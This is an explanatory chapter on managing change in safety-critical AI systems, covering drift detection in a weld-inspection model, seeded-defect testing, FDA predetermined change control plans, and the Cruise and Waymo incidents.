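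Drift, a change over time in a model's inputs, is the hardest kind of change to control because nobody decides to start it. For example, a scanner that installs its own updates could start sharpening images. A dutyholder can require approval for the other kinds of change, provided staff recognise them as changes.

### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Suppose drift reduces the AI's detection rate from 90% to 80%, so it misses 4 defective welds per 1,000 instead of 2. If ultrasound finds only the 54% of remaining defects that the safety case claims, the number of defective welds entering service rises from 0.84 to about 1.7 per 1,000, which exceeds the limit of 1.

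The everyday figures barely change. The AI flags about 36 films per 1,000 instead of 38. People who re-read 10% of the cleared films and spot 80% of the missed defects on them find 0.32 per 1,000 (4 × 0.10 × 0.80), or roughly one every 3,100 welds. After 3,100 welds, there is still a 37% chance that they have found none. Finding one would also prove little, because they would expect to find one every 6,250 welds even if the AI were working as well as before.

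To tell the two rates apart, the dutyholder needs an alarm limit that the AI would rarely reach at the old detection rate. Over 62,500 welds, re-reading would find about 10 missed defects at the old rate and 20 at the new one. An alarm set at 16 missed defects would go off by mistake about 5% of the time and catch the decline about 84% of the time. By then the AI would have missed 250 defects.

Staff can find out much sooner whether the AI has declined by mixing films of known defects into its work. Out of 100 such films, the AI would miss about 10 at the old rate and 20 at the new one. An alarm set at 16 misses would have a 4% chance of being false at the old rate and an 87% chance of catching the decline. If staff add 20 of these films to every 1,000 welds, the AI will have checked all 100 after 5,000 welds.

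| Source of evidence | Welds inspected | Real defects the AI misses meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading 10% of cleared films | 62,500 | 250 |
| Ultrasound on every cleared weld, if it finds 75% of missed defects | 7,200 | 29 |
| 20 seeded defects per 1,000 welds | 5,000 | 20 |

Ultrasound does nearly as well as seeding because it examines every cleared weld, but only if staff record each defect it finds as a miss by the AI instead of just repairing the weld. Seeding also shows whether the AI has become worse at finding defects. If re-reading or ultrasound starts to find twice as many missed defects, the reason may instead be that the welders are making twice as many.

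The stage at which staff introduce seeded defects determines which faults the check can reveal. Resubmitting stored digital images would give the same score however faint the new films became. Scanning old films again would reveal a faulty scanner, and X-raying specimen welds again would reveal both a faulty scanner and a fading X-ray tube. Neither would test detection of a new type of defect until someone made specimens of it. Staff also have to keep the seeded films out of the real weld records.

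A simpler check is to compare the brightness and other properties of each week's films with those of the test films. This doesn't require films with defects, so it could reveal a fading tube within days. A difference doesn't establish that the AI is missing more defects, but it is a good reason to run a seeded test early.

### Indicators tied to claims

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit, chosen so that crossing the limit casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case. UL 4600, the voluntary standard for autonomous products, uses the term this way. The table gives example indicators for the five claims about welds.

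| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Welders make at most 20 defective welds per 1,000 | Defective welds found in each batch of 1,000 | More than 23 |
| The AI finds at least 90% of them | Seeded defects it misses | 16 of 100 |
| Radiographers spot at least 80% of missed defects on films they re-read | Known defects they overlook | 16 of 50 |
| Ultrasound finds at least 54% of the rest | Specimen defects it finds | 10 or fewer of 20 |
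| Every result reaches the right record | Mismatches in a monthly audit | 1 |

The number of films the AI reads per hour would not belong in this table, because no safety claim depends on it. The number of leaks would be relevant, but it could take years to change.

A tight limit causes false alarms. If welders make 20 defective welds per 1,000 on average, about one batch of that size in five will have more than 23 by chance. That may be acceptable if the response is only to inspect the batch further. The dutyholder should decide on the response beforehand, because managers under pressure to finish a job can easily dismiss an unwelcome result as bad luck.

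### Running a model in shadow mode

Shadow mode, where nobody acts on the model's answers, is also useful after deployment. Developers can run a retrained version beside the current one and ask experts to read only the films on which the two disagree, perhaps 15 in 1,000. This shows which version is better, but not how good either one is, because the experts don't read films on which both versions miss a defect. For a car, shadow mode also cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a manoeuvre that the car never made.

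Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS, their method for estimating performance situation by situation, partly for this kind of data. Each new result updates the estimates only for situations in which it may have occurred. For instance, if the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

The researchers first simulated 5,000 operations in eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. The method started with almost no prior information about the failure rates. Its estimates converged on the rates the researchers had set, but stayed less certain for rare combinations. For a detector of people in road images, the method and pooling all the results both gave an average detection rate of 65%, but the method's uncertainty was about 21 times as large. That uncertainty was still below 0.2%, so the breakdown by situation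 is more useful than the corrected total.

Neither test used a model running in shadow mode on a live system, and the simulated failure rates never changed. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles drift poorly because it gives old and new results equal weight. Suppose the weld AI finds 900 of its first 1,000 defects and 160 of the next 200. The combined estimate is 88%, although the AI now finds only 80%. The additional results also reduce the calculated uncertainty from 0.20% to 0.17%. Using only the latest 200 defects would avoid this, but the estimate could then be wrong by five or six percentage points either way. Herd and colleagues suggest gradually discounting older results, but leave that for future work.

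### Making a change

Suppose the plant has to replace its scanner. The dutyholder first assesses the impact by listing everything that uses the scanned images, including the radiographers if they re-read films on a screen. It then decides which evidence still holds. The welders' production records and the ultrasound tests do not depend on the scanner, but the test of the AI does.

The retest takes little work if the dutyholder kept the original test films. Staff scan the 61 defects again and compare the AI's new result for each film with its earlier one. The model has not changed, so any different result must come from the new images. If the AI now misses 5 defects instead of 2, it fails. Staff should also rescan films of sound welds, because a sharper image might make harmless scratches look like cracks.

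If the AI passes, the dutyholder updates the argument to name the new scanner and cite the new results. The dutyholder also needs a way to revert, such as keeping the old scanner or having people read every film until the problem is solved. Reverting protects only future welds. If someone discovers a fault after 5,000 welds, people have to re-read the films that the AI cleared in that time, so the records must show which scanner and model version handled each film.

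A software correction, such as lowering the temperature trip to 105 °C, is usually easier to justify than retraining a model, because engineers can show that nothing else has changed. Suppose the old version of the weld AI found 180 of 200 test defects and the retrained version finds 186. The retrained version may have found 14 defects that the old one missed, but missed 8 that the old one found. If those 8 are large cracks, the new version could be more dangerous despite its better score. Testers therefore need to examine the newly missed defects as well as the total.

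### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical device manufacturers normally need a new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety. This discourages them from retraining a model, even when new data would improve it. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new authorisation. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main routes to market.

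The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the August 2025 edition keeps them. In these parts, the manufacturer describes each planned change, sets out how it will make and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The second part covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update. There the manufacturer should also specify what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift. If a new version fails its tests for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version.

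One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that detects misplaced feeding tubes on chest radiographs. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to find more of them and to adapt it to more X-ray machines, but not to add the detection of collapsed lungs, even if the software does that equally well. In another example, the manufacturer of ventilator software makes a planned change but has to determine the correct answers for its tests differently than the plan specifies. The manufacturer would probably have to apply again.

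The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version of a device with the original as well as with the version before it. Otherwise, if the plan allowed each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without any update failing the comparison.

The standard nuclear site licence already requires arrangements for controlling modifications, so a dutyholder could propose a similar plan for the weld AI. The plan might require each retrained version to find at least 59 of 61 new defects. But a version that finds only 90% of defects has a 5% chance of passing, and if the developers tried ten such versions, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a harder test after each failure.

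### Models that keep learning in service

The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, but it warns that these are more complex and suggests firm limits on what the updates can change. Continual learning is hard to justify mainly because the model changes faster than it can be tested. At 50 welds a day, the plant produces about one defect a day, so collecting 61 defects for a test takes about two months. A model that updated itself every night would change about 60 times in that period, so the test result would not describe any single version.

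The model also needs correct answers to learn from, but in service nobody knows the correct answers for most of the cleared films. If the model were trained on its own verdicts as if they were correct, every 1,000 welds would add 2 films of defects labelled as sound to its training data. These would be the kinds of defect it already misses, so it could become worse at finding them. Copies at different plants would also become increasingly different, so tests at one plant would provide little evidence about the model at another.

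Developers can get much of the benefit of continual learning by collecting films continuously, training a new version separately and releasing it only after a full test. The model adapts more slowly this way, which is a disadvantage if the inputs change quickly. Continual learning is easier to justify where safety does not depend on the model, as with a controller that adjusts cooling water within limits set by a mechanical stop.

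### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises an investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. It classified the crash as a side impact.

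Analysts could easily list pulling over as a control and overlook that it can also cause harm. With someone under the car, pulling over was very dangerous. An STPA team would have had to ask when the command to pull over causes harm and what the software must know before giving it. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after this kind of crash.

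By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Cruise staff did not mention it in their first meetings with several regulators that day. They planned to play the full video and let officials ask questions, but in three meetings poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise sent the full video to the federal road safety regulator within hours, but showed journalists a video that ended just before the taxi hit the woman.

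Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors, and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators. It could not establish for certain which video the California Department of Motor Vehicles saw. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis the following month. Correcting the software could not by itself restore the permits, because regulators rely on the operator to tell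 them when new evidence contradicts its safety case.

### The Waymo school bus recall

Waymo's recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 shows how a change to one part of a system can invalidate the evidence for another. Its cars had long had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on too soon.

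Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives the dates. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator.)

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the new software widely |
| 22 September | First known incident, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such incidents and find the cause |
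| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All affected cars receive it |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

The feature that moves the vehicle out of the way had not changed, so a review of only the changed code would have missed the hazard. The analysts needed to find every feature that used the predictions and check whether it was still safe with the new predictions. Waymo's correction prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the way.

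Waymo found the problem by counting how often its cars passed school buses, which is much closer to a safety performance indicator than a crash count is. Even so, Waymo did not correct the first car until more than six weeks after the first known incident. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove about 12 million miles in that time.

Waymo disclosed 12 traffic citations in the recall report. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, including five after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had the correction yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it across the fleet until 17 November.

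The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo did narrow its operating conditions in a later recall, restricting freeway driving in 2026 because its cars could enter closed construction zones at speed (NHTSA said the remedy was still under development). But its cars were still encountering school buses in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, two months after the correction.

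NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a Waymo that stopped for a school bus loading children, then asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

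The corrected software could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this, because the human assistant made the mistake. NHTSA's current inquiry into the recall, which Reuters reported in November, therefore has to establish what caused each later incident before anyone can say whether the correction failed. Waymo could guard against a wrong answer from the assistant by keeping the car still whenever either the software detects active signals or the assistant reports them.
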